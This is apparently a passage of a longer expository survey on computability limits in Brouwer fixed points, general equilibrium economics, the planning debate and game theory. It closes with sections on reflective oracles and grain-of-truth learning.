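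Suppose an algorithm Z could find a zero of every such function to within 1/4. By Kleene's recursion theorem, we can write a program for a that has access to its own text and so can run Z on the function f with this a. Until Z outputs a number, the program approximates a by 0. If Z outputs c after k steps, the program sets a to −2⁻ᵏ when c is below 1.5, and to 2⁻ᵏ otherwise. In the first case the only zero is above 2, and in the second it is below 1, so c is wrong by more than 1/2. If Z never outputs a number, then a = 0 and Z has failed on a function with infinitely many zeros.

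### A map with no computable fixed point

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that every continuous map of a square into itself has a fixed point, meaning a point that the map leaves where it was. If someone crumples a square sheet of paper and presses it flat inside its original outline, at least one point of the paper ends up directly above its old position. The theorem holds in every finite dimension. For an interval, it follows from the intermediate value theorem, because the fixed points of f are the zeros of x − f(x). So a computable map of an interval into itself always has a computable fixed point.

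In two dimensions, a computable map may have no computable fixed point. Vladimir Orevkov found such maps in 1963, and Günter Baigger did in 1985. A map that moves every point halfway towards some uncomputable point also has no computable fixed point, but the map itself is uncomputable, since anyone who could compute it could also compute its fixed point.

Both constructions need a list of intervals that covers every computable number between 0 and 1 but not every real number. One way to get it goes back to a tree that Kleene described in 1952. This method uses infinite sequences b₁, b₂, b₃, … of zeros and ones, with the rule that bᵢ must differ from the output of program i on input i, if there is one. We discard a finite string of length n if running each of the first n programs for n steps shows a violation. No computable sequence satisfies the rule, because if program i outputs bⱼ on each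 input j, then it outputs bᵢ on input i, which the rule forbids. Some sequences do satisfy it, such as the one in which bᵢ is 1 if program i outputs 0 on input i, and 0 otherwise.

Each sequence can be read as the binary digits of a number after the point. The numbers whose digits begin with 011 fill the interval from 3/8 to 1/2. An algorithm can list the intervals of all discarded strings. Together these intervals cover every computable number between 0 and 1, so the numbers left over are all uncomputable.

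Each rectangle has one interval as its width and one as its height, and together the rectangles cover every computable point of the square. The uncovered points lie on horizontal and vertical lines that cross the whole square. The remaining step is to find a computable map that moves every covered point.

As Potgieter explains, Orevkov adds the rectangles one at a time and sends all their points to the border of the square, while points already on the border stay put. Each new rectangle has a free side, from which one can squash it onto the sides where the map is already defined. A quarter turn of the square then completes the map. Every covered point lands on the border, so a fixed point would have to be on the border, but the quarter turn moves every border point. Orevkov's map is defined only at computable points, and no continuous map of the whole square extends it.

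Baigger's map is defined on the whole square as the limit of maps built in stages. Each stage has a target, the first point on the diagonal that the rectangles listed so far don't cover. The map for that stage moves points well inside those rectangles a short distance towards the target. The movement shrinks to nothing near the edge of the covered region, and all other points stay where they are. At the next stage the region is larger and the target may be further along the diagonal, so near the old edge the direction of movement turns gradually from the old target to the new one. Points deep inside keep their old movement, which makes the limit computable. Every computable point is eventually deep inside and moves. Brouwer's theorem still guarantees fixed points, and they all lie on the uncovered lines.

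The gradual turn is the step that needs two dimensions. On a line, leftward movement can change gradually to rightward movement only by passing through zero, which creates a fixed point.

In one dimension, each function has a program that computes one of its zeros, but no single program works for all functions. For Baigger's map, no program computes any fixed point. *Connected Choice and the Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem* (Brattka, Le Roux and colleagues, 2012) proves that in two or more dimensions, finding a fixed point is exactly as hard as finding an infinite path through an infinite tree of zeros and ones. With a device that answers halting questions, one could find such a path by asking at each fork whether a search for the end of the left-hand branch ever stops, and going right if it does.

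If a computable map of the square has exactly one fixed point, that point is computable. To find it, we divide the square into small squares. If the map moves every point of a small square, a finite calculation can confirm this, because the distance moved never falls below some positive amount. Eventually only the squares that touch the fixed point are left, and using smaller squares locates it more precisely. The same method works for any isolated fixed point, meaning one with no others nearby, if we start from a small enough square around it. So none of the fixed points of Baigger's map is isolated.

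Requiring a map to shrink all distances by some fixed factor below 1 guarantees a unique fixed point. Brattka and colleagues show that if the map may instead stretch distances by up to a given factor above 1, however close to 1, finding a fixed point is as hard as in the general case.

### From fixed points to market prices

An economy has many markets, and the price in one affects demand in the others. Suppose that Ann owns 10 loaves of bread, Ben owns 20 bottles of wine, and each spends half of what their goods are worth on bread and half on wine. Only relative prices matter, so we can let a loaf cost p and a bottle 1 − p. The excess demand for a good is the amount people want minus the amount there is:

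- For bread it is (10 − 15p)/p.
- For wine it is (15p − 10)/(1 − p).

At p = 1/2, people want 5 more loaves than there are and 5 fewer bottles. At p = 2/3, both markets clear, and a loaf is worth two bottles. At every price, if you multiply each good's excess demand by its price and add the results, you get zero, because people spend exactly what they have. Economists call this Walras's law.

An equilibrium is a list of prices at which no good has positive excess demand and any good in surplus is free. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu used a fixed-point theorem to prove in 1954 that an equilibrium exists under broad conditions. Suppose, for simplicity, that excess demand is continuous and defined at all prices. Given any list of prices that adds up to 1, raise the price of each good in excess demand by the amount of the excess, then rescale the prices so that they add up to 1 again. By Brouwer's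 theorem, this adjustment has a fixed point, a list of prices that it leaves unchanged. If any good were in excess demand at these prices, rescaling would lower every positive price that had not been raised. Since no price changes, every good with a positive price would have to be in excess demand. The total value of excess demand would then be positive, which Walras's law rules out. So the fixed point is an equilibrium.

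Hirofumi Uzawa proved in 1962 that one can also go the other way and derive Brouwer's theorem from the existence of market equilibrium. Let f be any continuous map that takes lists of prices adding up to 1 to other such lists. Velupillai (2005), in *The Foundations of Computable General Equilibrium Theory*, gives Uzawa's formula for turning f into an excess demand function X:

X(p) = f(p) − μ(p)p, where μ(p) = (p · f(p)) / (p · p)

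Here p · q means multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding the results. The number μ(p) makes p · X(p) = 0, which is Walras's law. For example, suppose f takes the prices (0.8, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.5). Then μ is 0.5/0.68, about 0.735, and X is about (−0.088, 0.353). The first good is in surplus and the second is scarce, and 0.8 × 0.088 equals 0.2 × 0.353 apart from rounding.

At an equilibrium p of X, no entry of X(p) is positive, so by Walras's law the entry is zero for every good with a positive price. For a free good, the entry equals that good's entry in f(p), which cannot be negative, so it is also zero. Hence f(p) = μ(p)p. The entries of f(p) and of p each add up to 1, so μ(p) = 1 and p is a fixed point of f.

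The formula uses only arithmetic, so a program for f gives a program for X. With three goods, the possible prices form a triangle, and a computable change of coordinates turns Baigger's map on the square into a map on the triangle. Applying the formula to this map gives a computable excess demand function with no computable equilibrium.

A further step is needed to show that a group of consumers could behave this way. Wong and Richter (1999), in *Non-computability of competitive equilibrium*, supply it with a computable version of a theorem about which functions can be the excess demand of an economy. They obtain an exchange economy, in which people trade goods but produce none, whose components are all computable but whose equilibria are not.

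Richter and Wong prove that a consumer with a computable utility function still has a computable best choice at any computable prices and income, as long as a mixture of two bundles is never worse than both. In *Computability, Definability, and Bounded Rationality*, they list other parts of economic theory that still hold when everything must be computable, including the theorems that relate equilibrium to efficiency, although an equilibrium may no longer exist.

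Economies like this one are exceptional. Debreu proved in 1970 that when demand is smooth, almost all exchange economies have only finitely many equilibria. Each equilibrium is then isolated, so it is computable if excess demand is computable.

### Approximate equilibria

Governments and international organisations use computable general equilibrium models to estimate the effects of taxes and trade policies. Velupillai argues that these models are not computable in the strict sense, although their name and a leading textbook suggest otherwise. The models rest on Brouwer's theorem, through Uzawa's equivalence, and on a method for finding fixed points that Herbert Scarf set out in a 1973 book.

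Methods of this kind rely on Sperner's lemma, a fact about labelled triangles. For three goods, they divide the triangle of possible prices into many small triangles and label each corner of a small triangle 1, 2 or 3, according to a good whose price f lowers there. A price of zero cannot fall, so corners on the side of the large triangle where good 3 is free can only be labelled 1 or 2.

Every edge with the labels 1 and 2 counts as a door. The side where good 3 is free runs from a corner labelled 1 to a corner labelled 2, so it has an odd number of doors. A walk enters through one of these doors and stops if the third corner of the small triangle has the label 3. Otherwise that triangle has exactly one other door, and the walk continues through it. The walk never returns to a triangle it has left, so it either stops inside or leaves through another door on the same side. Each walk that leaves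 uses two of that side's doors. Because the number of doors there is odd, at least one walk stops inside, at a triangle with all three labels.

At each corner of this triangle, f lowers a different one of the three prices. The corners are close together and f is continuous, so no price can rise by much anywhere in the triangle. Since the prices add up to 1, none can fall by much either. Every point of the triangle is therefore an approximate fixed point.

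Computing the labels seems to require testing whether f lowers a price, but no algorithm can always do this when the change may be zero. Kawai (2026), in *Constructive equivalence between Brouwer's fixed-point theorem and weak König's lemma*, avoids the problem with two overlapping conditions, such as "f moves this point by more than ε" and "f moves this point by less than 2ε", for a small ε > 0. At least one of them is true, and an accurate enough calculation can confirm one. If it confirms the second condition at any grid point, the search ends. Otherwise, f moves every grid point by more than ε, and the labels are easy to compute.

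So an algorithm can always find prices at which every market clears to within any chosen tolerance, even in the economy of Wong and Richter, but those prices may be far from any equilibrium. In the market with the flat stretch, if a is 2⁻⁵⁰, supply and demand at a price of 1.9 differ by less than a quadrillionth of a unit, but the only equilibrium is just below 1. Scarf warned that using a fine grid does not guarantee that the result is close to a true fixed point.

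Velupillai locates the problem in a later step of the standard proof. The proof uses finer and finer grids, gets an approximate fixed point from each, and then selects a sequence of these points that converges. No general algorithm can make this selection. Richter and Wong (1999), in *What Can Economists Compute?*, give a general algorithm whose approximations converge without this selection, but they also show that no general method can control the error. The running total for the number s likewise converges to s, but one cannot calculate at any stage how much is still missing.

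Velupillai is right that no algorithm finds the equilibrium for every f, and this follows from Baigger's map and Uzawa's formula. His own proof assumes such an algorithm and infers that the halting problem would be decidable, but it gives no translation of arbitrary programs into economies. Without one, an algorithm that always finishes does not contradict the undecidability of halting. He also writes that Brouwer's theorem yields "only non-recursive reals" (uncomputable ones) for computable inputs, but a map that sends every point to the centre of the square is a counterexample.

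He goes further and denies that Scarf's output has any meaningful connection with the equilibrium. But the output has a clear meaning, since it lists prices at which markets nearly clear. In the market with the flat stretch, 1.9 would be an exact equilibrium if supply were smaller by 2⁻⁵⁰, and nobody measures supply that precisely. This becomes a problem when someone uses the model to predict a price, because the data would fit any price from just below 1 to just above 2.

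In *Uncomputability and undecidability in economic theory* (2009), Velupillai calls approximation the more empirically relevant question but leaves it aside. *The Computational Complexity of Multi-player Concave Games and Kakutani Fixed Points* (2022) instead defines an approximate market equilibrium because of the limits of computation. In *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008), Yannakakis notes that exact solutions may be irrational even when all the inputs are fractions. One therefore has to specify what an algorithm should produce, such as a yes-or-no answer or a value to a given precision.

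### Economies described by polynomials

For many economies, algorithms can do much more. In 1948 Alfred Tarski published a procedure that decides every statement about real numbers built from polynomial equations and inequalities with whole-number coefficients, the words "and", "or" and "not", and the phrases "for every real number" and "there is a real number". The procedure removes the unknowns one at a time. For example, "there is a real number x with x² + bx + c = 0" is true exactly when b² − 4c is at least 0, which does not involve x. Once the unknowns are gone, only comparisons between whole numbers remain.

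If polynomials with whole-number coefficients describe an economy, "this economy has an equilibrium in which bread costs less than 1/2" is a statement of this kind. By deciding such statements and halving the price range each time, one can find equilibrium prices to within any chosen error, guaranteed. One can also decide whether the equilibrium is unique. Kubler and Schmedders (2010) study these economies in *Competitive equilibria in semi-algebraic economies*. The market for bread and wine is one of them, since multiplying out the fractions leaves 10 − 15p = 0, but the economy of Wong and Richter cannot be described by such polynomials.

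Velupillai's 2009 paper reaches the opposite result for polynomials by restricting the unknowns to whole numbers or fractions, since actual prices come in whole units such as cents. Deciding whether a polynomial for excess demand can equal zero is then Hilbert's tenth problem, which is undecidable for whole numbers and, by the 2026 proof, for fractions too.

This argument assumes that any polynomial could be an excess demand function and that prices have no upper limit. If prices are capped, one can check every combination of whole-number prices. Most traders also don't need an exact whole-number solution. The equation 6p = 119 has no whole-number solution, but a price of 20 leaves the market only one unit out of balance.

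### The dispute over economic planning

Since the 1920s, economists have argued over whether a planning authority could replace markets. Ludwig von Mises argued that a planner could not calculate rationally without market prices, and Friedrich Hayek argued that it could never collect the knowledge scattered among millions of people. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied with proposals for a socialist economy that would set prices by trial and error, and some recent writers argue that modern computers make planning feasible.

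Nguyen (2024), in *The Incompleteness of Central Planning*, uses computability theory to argue that all such planning would be impossible even if the planner had every relevant fact and unlimited computing power, because no algorithm can solve the planner's problem. Allin Cottrell, Paul Cockshott and Greg Michaelson, who defend planning by computer, conceded in 2007 that no finite algorithm can compute the equilibrium of standard economic theory, but they did not accept that this rules out planning in general.

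The theorems refute the claim that a computer given a full description of any economy could always calculate its equilibrium prices to a known accuracy. But they don't rule out the calculation when a planner needs only prices at which markets nearly clear, or when the economy has isolated equilibria or can be described by polynomials.

The theorems do not favour markets over planners either. If traders and firms follow rules that a program could carry out, a computer with the same information could simulate them and arrive at the same prices, whether or not those prices are an equilibrium. Nguyen answers that human minds can do what no machine can. He bases this on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that no consistent system of axioms that an algorithm can list settles every question of arithmetic. But Gödel's own conclusion, which Nguyen quotes, is only that either the mind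 surpasses all machines or there are questions about numbers that the mind cannot decide.

Hayek's argument is about how a planner would obtain the facts, so it does not depend on any of these theorems. Velupillai, whose work Nguyen relies on, says the planning debate is less about computability than about complexity, meaning how much work a calculation takes. Vilfredo Pareto raised that difficulty early in the twentieth century, when he counted 70,699 equations for an economy of 100 people and 700 goods.

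## Equilibria in games played by programs

A trader in a large market can take prices as given, because one person's purchases hardly change them. When there are only a few participants, each one's best choice depends on what the others choose. Game theory studies such situations, and its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

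Suppose two players, Row and Column, each secretly choose heads or tails. If both choose heads, Column pays Row 3 dollars, and if both choose tails, Column pays Row 1 dollar. If the choices differ, nobody pays. Row therefore receives:

| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row: heads | 3 | 0 |
| Row: tails | 0 | 1 |

No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium. If the choices match, Column would gain by switching, and if they differ, Row would. Now suppose each player chooses heads with probability 1/4. Column expects to pay 3 × 1/4 = 3/4 with heads and 1 × 3/4 = 3/4 with tails. Row also expects 3/4 from either choice, so neither player gains by switching. These probabilities are a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies, meaning strategies that choose at random. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if the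 players may randomise.

### Finite games

If all payoffs are fractions, an algorithm can find an equilibrium by trying every combination of actions that the players might use with positive probability. In the game above, each player may use heads, tails or both, so there are nine combinations. For each one, the algorithm looks for probabilities that give all of a player's used actions the same expected payoff and no unused action a higher one. With two players, these conditions are linear equations and inequalities, which an algorithm can solve exactly. If both players use both actions, Column's probability q of heads must satisfy 3q = 1 − q, so q = 1/4. The other eight combinations fail. By Nash's theorem, at least one combination works in every game, so the search always succeeds, though it may take a very long time.

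With three or more players, the conditions contain products of probabilities, and the solutions may be irrational, as *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) notes. But the conditions are still polynomial, so Tarski's procedure can test each combination and approximate the probabilities to any accuracy.

The situation changes if the payoffs are computable real numbers, which an algorithm can only approximate. Prasad (2009), in *The rationality/computability trade-off in finite games*, shows that each such game has an equilibrium with computable strategies, but that no single algorithm finds an equilibrium for every game. The existence result follows from Tarski's work. For the right choice of which actions each player uses, the equilibria are the real solutions of a polynomial system with computable coefficients, and any such system that has a real solution also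 has a computable one.

One player with two actions is enough to prove the second half. Suppose the player can take either 0 or r, where r is a computable number. The player must take r if it is positive and 0 if r is negative, and may take either if r = 0. Now suppose an algorithm outputs "take r" after reading approximations to r that are all 0, the best of them accurate to within 2⁻ⁿ. This output is wrong if r = −2⁻ⁿ, which fits the same approximations. Similarly, the output "take 0" is wrong if r = 2⁻ⁿ. Reading the text of the program for r does not help because, as with the nearly flat curve, Kleene's theorem provides a program for r that runs the algorithm on this same game and then gives r the sign that makes the output wrong.

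Knowing that r is at least 0, or that it is at most 0, would be enough for the player, who doesn't need to know whether r is exactly 0. But Crook and Pauly (2021) point out in *The Weihrauch degree of finding Nash equilibria in multiplayer games* that no algorithm can always pick a true statement from these two.

Such a mistake, however, reduces the player's payoff only slightly. A player who will accept a payoff within a cent of the best can compute r to within a cent and choose according to the sign of the result. Prasad shows that approximate equilibria are computable in general.

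### How uncomputable the task is

One way to compare two uncomputable problems is to ask whether a single use of a device that solves the second, with ordinary computation before and after, would solve the first. *How Incomputable is Finding Nash Equilibria?* (Pauly, 2010) uses this method for games with real-number payoffs. Finding an equilibrium in which no player randomises, in games that have one, is exactly as hard as choosing the largest payoff in a one-player game. Finding a mixed equilibrium, in which players may randomise, is strictly harder, even in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

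The extra difficulty comes from division. *How discontinuous is Computing Nash Equilibria?* (Pauly, 2009) replaces the payoffs 3 and 1 in the heads-or-tails game with a and b. If both are positive, each player chooses heads with probability b/(a + b) in the only equilibrium. This probability is 1/4 for payoffs of 0.003 and 0.001, and 3/4 for payoffs of 0.001 and 0.003. If both payoffs are 0, every strategy is equally good. So a device that finds equilibria can also divide x by y when y might be 0, if any answer from 0 to 1 is acceptable in that case. No algorithm can do this, because as long as x and y both look like 0, their ratio could be anything from 0 to 1.

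For two players, finding an equilibrium is exactly as hard as performing some finite number of these divisions at once. Crook and Pauly prove that two rounds of divisions are enough for any number of players, where the second round may depend on the results of the first. They suspect that one round is enough but have not proved it. They also conclude that a randomised algorithm can find equilibria without ever outputting a wrong one. The algorithm sometimes fails to output any equilibrium, and they can give no lower bound on its chance of success.

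Finding fixed points of maps of a square is harder than finding Nash equilibria of finite games. If a device that finds these equilibria could also find fixed points, Baigger's map could be translated into a finite game with computable payoffs. That game has a computable equilibrium, from which one could compute a fixed point of the map. This is impossible because Baigger's map has no computable fixed point.

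### Games with infinitely many moves

If the players choose from infinitely many actions, it may be impossible even to check a proposed equilibrium. *Computability of Nash Equilibrium* proves this for two players with computable payoffs, and a one-player example shows why. Suppose the payoff for choosing the number x is 1 if a program M halts within x steps, and 0 otherwise. Then choosing 0 is optimal exactly when M never halts, which no algorithm can decide for every M.

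In *Effective computability of winning strategies* (1957), Michael Rabin described a game in which one player can always win, but no program can play the winning strategy. The game has only three moves, and anyone can check who has won. A simplified version goes as follows:

1. Player 1 names a program p.
2. Player 2 names a number j.
3. Player 1 names a number k.

Player 1 wins if p halts within k steps but not within j steps, and otherwise Player 2 wins. Running p for at most k steps shows who has won. Player 2 can always win by naming the number of steps that p takes to halt, or any number if p never halts. But if a program could find a winning j for every p, we could solve the halting problem by running p for j steps, because if p had not halted by then, it never would.

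In Rabin's game, Player 1 chooses a number i, Player 2 chooses j, and Player 1 then chooses k. Player 1 wins if i + j = g(k), where g is a fixed computable function. The values of g leave out infinitely many numbers, so Player 2 can always choose a j that makes i + j one of the missing numbers. But the values of g include at least one member of every infinite set that a program can list. A program that chose j for Player 2 would produce infinitely many different sums i + j as i varied. At least one of those sums would be a value of g, so Player 1 could beat the program for some i.

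If each player had only finitely many moves, Player 2 could find a winning move by checking every continuation. Here, Player 2 has to know that none of the infinitely many possible values of k wins. Winning strategies can be even harder to find in games that go on forever. Blass (1972) showed that when the rules are computable, winning strategies always lie within a certain extension of the arithmetical hierarchy, but may lie arbitrarily high in that extension.

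### Repeated games

In another kind of infinite game, the players repeat a small game forever. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A strategy for the repeated game determines a player's next move from all earlier moves, and each player wants the highest long-run average payoff.

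In the 1990s, Vicki Knoblauch found a computable strategy for this game that has a best response but no computable one. Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, generalise the result. Their proof uses two groups of programs:

- Group A contains every program that outputs 0 when it runs on its own number.
- Group B contains every program that halts on its own number with any other output.

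No program that always halts can output 1 for every member of A and 0 for every member of B. Suppose program k did this and were run on the number k. If it output 0, then k would be in A, so it should have output 1. If it output 1, then k would be in B, so it should have output 0.

Player 2 can turn this into a test, using a strategy that a program can carry out. Rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on are test rounds. In round 2ᵗ, Player 1 should cooperate if program t is in A and defect if it is in B, and may do either if program t never halts on its own number. Player 2 cannot check the answer immediately, so it keeps running program t for longer and longer as the game goes on. It cooperates until it finds a wrong answer, then defects forever.

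Player 1's best response is to give the right answer in every test round and defect in all others. Test rounds become so rare that they don't affect the average payoff, which is 5. But if we read "cooperate" as 1 and "defect" as 0, a program that passed every test would output 1 for all of A and 0 for all of B. No program can do this, so every computable strategy fails some test. Player 2 eventually detects the failure, and Player 1's average payoff is then at most 1.

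Dargaj and Simonsen determine which two-player games allow this. A player's minmax payoff is the most they can get when the opponent takes the action that is worst for them. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1. If a player has at least two actions, the opponent has a computable strategy with no computable best response exactly when some outcome gives the player more than their minmax payoff. Rock-paper-scissors fails this condition because every move has a reply that wins, and no outcome is better than winning. A player facing a program can therefore run it to get its next move and play the reply that beats it. One can check the condition for any game by reading through its payoff table once.

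The same condition allows a computable strategy with no best response. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma, Player 2 defects until Player 1 first cooperates, in round t. After that, Player 2 cooperates except in rounds whose number is a multiple of t + 1. The longer Player 1 waits before cooperating, the higher the average payoff Player 1 can get. But if Player 1 never cooperates, Player 2 always defects, and Player 1 gains nothing by waiting.

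A strategy with no computable best response may be a poor choice for the player who uses it, so Dargaj and Simonsen ask when such a strategy can be part of a Nash equilibrium. They find that this requires some equilibrium of the repeated game to give the responding player more than their minmax payoff. It is possible in the stag hunt, where a player can get 1 by hunting hares alone but both get 3 if they hunt a stag together. It is impossible in the game Deadlock, although Deadlock does have computable strategies with no computable best response outside equilibrium.

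These results depend on how the players value the future. If each round counts for a fixed fraction less than the one before, rounds in the distant future hardly matter. Player 1 can then run Player 2's program on every possible sequence of moves up to some late round and compute a nearly best response. John Nachbar and William Zame showed in 1996 that an exact best response may still be uncomputable. If players instead care about their average payoff over the long run, even nearly best responses can be uncomputable. In the test game, a computable strategy gets at most 1, while the best response gets 5.

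### Programs that predict each other

Now suppose that two programs must predict each other in matching pennies. Each chooses heads or tails and can read the other's text. Row wins if the choices match, and Column wins if they differ. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses this game to show that if each program runs the other to see what it will do, Row runs Column, which runs Row, and so on forever. The economist Ken Binmore had described the difficulty in 1987, writing that a universal machine can run any opponent but cannot "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate" in the game.

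No program can correctly predict every player's move from the player's text. Suppose a program P takes the text of any player and always outputs "heads" or "tails". By Kleene's recursion theorem, we can write a player that runs P on its own text and then plays the opposite, so P is wrong about this player. A correct prediction would be a fixed point of the function that swaps heads and tails, which has none.

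This proof needs a player that can run P and still make a move. If all players must move within a million steps, a predictor can run each of them for a million steps and always be right, because no player has enough time to run the predictor. The problem returns if the predictor and the players all have a device that answers halting questions about ordinary programs. With the device, the predictor can predict any ordinary program, but not every machine that has the same device.

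Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, avoids the problem by restricting the games and the opponents. Two algorithms, each given the other's description, can both act rationally if they play only games from a class he calls solvable and face only rational opponents. The outcome is then a Nash equilibrium. Rational play is also possible on many other combinations of games and opponents, but no single algorithm is rational on all of them.

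In matching pennies, every program that plays Row's part loses to some opponent. Let R be any such program, and let Column run R and play the opposite, so that R loses. A program that does the opposite of R would beat this opponent, but it would lose to one that runs it and plays the opposite.

### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues remove the contradiction by making some predictions random. Their programs can flip coins and consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?" M may consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds. They call an oracle reflective if it meets these conditions.

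Suppose a program M queries whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the answer is yes with probability q, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were above 1/2, then 1 − q would be below 1/2 and the answer would always have to be no, which would make q = 0. If q were below 1/2, the answer would always have to be yes, which would make q = 1. The only consistent value is q = 1/2, the fixed point of the map from q to 1 − q. Without randomness there would be no consistent answer, because swapping yes and no has no fixed point.

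A single oracle has to do this for all programs at once. To prove that one exists, Fallenstein and colleagues assign a number v(M) to every program M, for the probability that M outputs 1, and a number q(M, p) to every question, for the probability of a yes. From any such assignment they get a new one by these rules:

- If M has halted, the new v(M) is 1 or 0, according to its output.
- If M's next step is an ordinary one, the new v(M) is the old value for the program that remains after this step.
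- If the next step is a coin flip or a question to the oracle, the new v(M) is the average of the old values for the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities. For a question, the old q provides the weights.
- The new q(M, p) is 1 if the old v(M) is above p and 0 if it is below p. If the two are equal, it can be any number from 0 to 1.

An assignment that these rules can leave unchanged gives a reflective oracle. The proof that one exists uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to rules that permit a range of values. Without the range in the last rule, q would jump from 0 to 1, and the program that contradicts its own prediction would have no consistent value.

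If a program M might run forever, v(M) only has to lie between the probability that M outputs 1 and the probability that M does not output 0. A reflective oracle therefore answers questions even about programs that never halt, but its answers don't show that the programs don't halt, so it is not a halting tester.

An agent can choose between two actions, 0 and 1, by asking the oracle a single question. Suppose that utilities lie between 0 and 1, and let E be a program that simulates the result of each action, giving utilities u₀ and u₁, and then outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2. E's overall probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2 and acts on the answer. The simulation can include other agents of the same kind without looping, because each of them only asks the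 oracle one question and acts.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium of a finite game with rational payoffs arises from some reflective oracle. In matching pennies, each agent chooses heads half the time. In a game with several equilibria, such as two drivers choosing a side of the road, the shared oracle determines which one the agents play. Programs that only read their opponent's text would need another way to coordinate.

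The result also assumes that randomising carries no penalty. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) considers a version of rock-paper-scissors that deducts 1 from a program's payoff for playing a definite move and 2 for randomising. Against any opponent, some definite move does at least as well as randomising before these penalties and has the smaller penalty, so neither program randomises in an equilibrium. But for any two definite moves, at least one player would do better by switching, so the game has no Nash equilibrium.

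### How close a program can come to a reflective oracle

No program can compute the answers of an oracle that also covers programs that may run forever. The proof uses the groups A and B from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. For any number t, let M be a program that runs program t on input t, then outputs 1 if the result is 0 and 0 otherwise. A reflective oracle asked whether M outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 always answers yes if t is in A and always answers no if t is in B. A program that could approximate the probability of a yes could therefore separate the two groups, which is impossible.

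But *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proved that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. A program can output guesses for each probability that converge to the right value, but one never knows how close the current guess is. The paper compares such a program to an anytime algorithm, which one can stop at any moment to get a preliminary answer. The running total for the uncomputable number s converges in the same way.

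For programs that consult the oracle a limited number of times and only ask questions from a finite set, Fallenstein and colleagues show how to build a finite game whose Nash equilibria provide suitable answers. Any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria of finite games can therefore find these answers.

### The grain of truth problem

The agents in *Reflective Oracles* know which programs they are playing against. Players who don't know this need beliefs about each other's strategies. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players in a repeated game who update their beliefs by the rules of probability and maximise their expected payoff. They showed that these players eventually play approximately a Nash equilibrium if each player's initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that those beliefs give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

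This condition is hard to meet because the class of strategies must contain the best responses to beliefs about that same class. A small class can work. One example, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the class of strategies that cooperate until some round t and then defect forever, or start defecting earlier if either player defects. Whatever a player believes about the opponent's t, some strategy in this class is a best response.

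No ordinary program can compute the predictions that follow from beliefs giving positive probability to every computable strategy. If one could, a computable strategy could run that program and always make the move predicted to be less likely. This is a contradiction, because a player with those beliefs should learn to predict every computable strategy, including this one. Best responses to such beliefs may therefore be uncomputable and fall outside the class of computable strategies.

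*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) solves the problem with a reflective oracle. Its class of strategies contains every strategy a program can play with the oracle's help, including all computable ones. The class also contains a mixture that gives positive weight to each of its strategies, which players can use as their belief about each opponent. Best responses are in the class too, because a program can compare the values of two actions with one query to the oracle, which breaks any tie. Players who share the oracle and hold these beliefs therefore meet Kalai and Lehrer's condition. Even if the players don't know the game, some limit-computable strategies eventually come close to best responses in every computable game.

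Earlier theorems seemed to exclude a solution of this kind. Nachbar had proved that no class of strategies can meet four plausible conditions at once. Wyeth and colleagues show that their class violates one of them, purity. This condition requires that for every randomising strategy in the class, the class also contain a deterministic one that only makes moves the first strategy makes with at least some fixed probability. Their class contains a strategy that, in each round t, uses the oracle to find which of two moves program t is more likely to make, and makes the other. Every deterministic strategy in the class is some program t, and in round t it makes a move that this strategy never makes.

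Dean Foster and Peyton Young had raised a different objection. Adding a small random real number to each payoff gives exact ties probability zero. In matching pennies, rational players then never randomise, so they cannot learn to predict each other without one exploiting the other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and does not allow arbitrary real payoffs, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs to make ties exact. The reply is sound, but it shows how much the solution depends on exact ties, which are unlikely in practice.

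The assumption that all players use the same oracle is a larger problem. Wyeth and colleagues call it critical and find it "hard to see how" anyone could justify it, although they suggest it may fit members of a common culture. Players with different oracles might each play their part of a different equilibrium, like two drivers following the rules of different countries.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the approach to agents whose predictions cover the whole universe, including the agents themselves. It defines a new kind of reflective oracle for this purpose and proves that one exists.

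### Rational choice and reading source code

In online discussions of decision theory, some people argue that perfect rationality is uncomputable. They imagine offering an agent a prize for correctly saying whether a program halts. An agent that always made the best choice would then solve the halting problem. This is true if the agent has to choose correctly for every program. But no algorithm could run these bets either, because it would have to know that a program never halts before paying the prize for a correct "runs forever".

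When the payoffs are computable, how much a player is disadvantaged by being a program depends on the game. In a one-player game with finitely many actions, a program can get arbitrarily close to the best payoff. In Rabin's game, every program playing as Player 2 loses to some opening move, although a winning reply to that move exists. So the argument holds for some games with simple rules, but it doesn't show that programs must choose badly in general.

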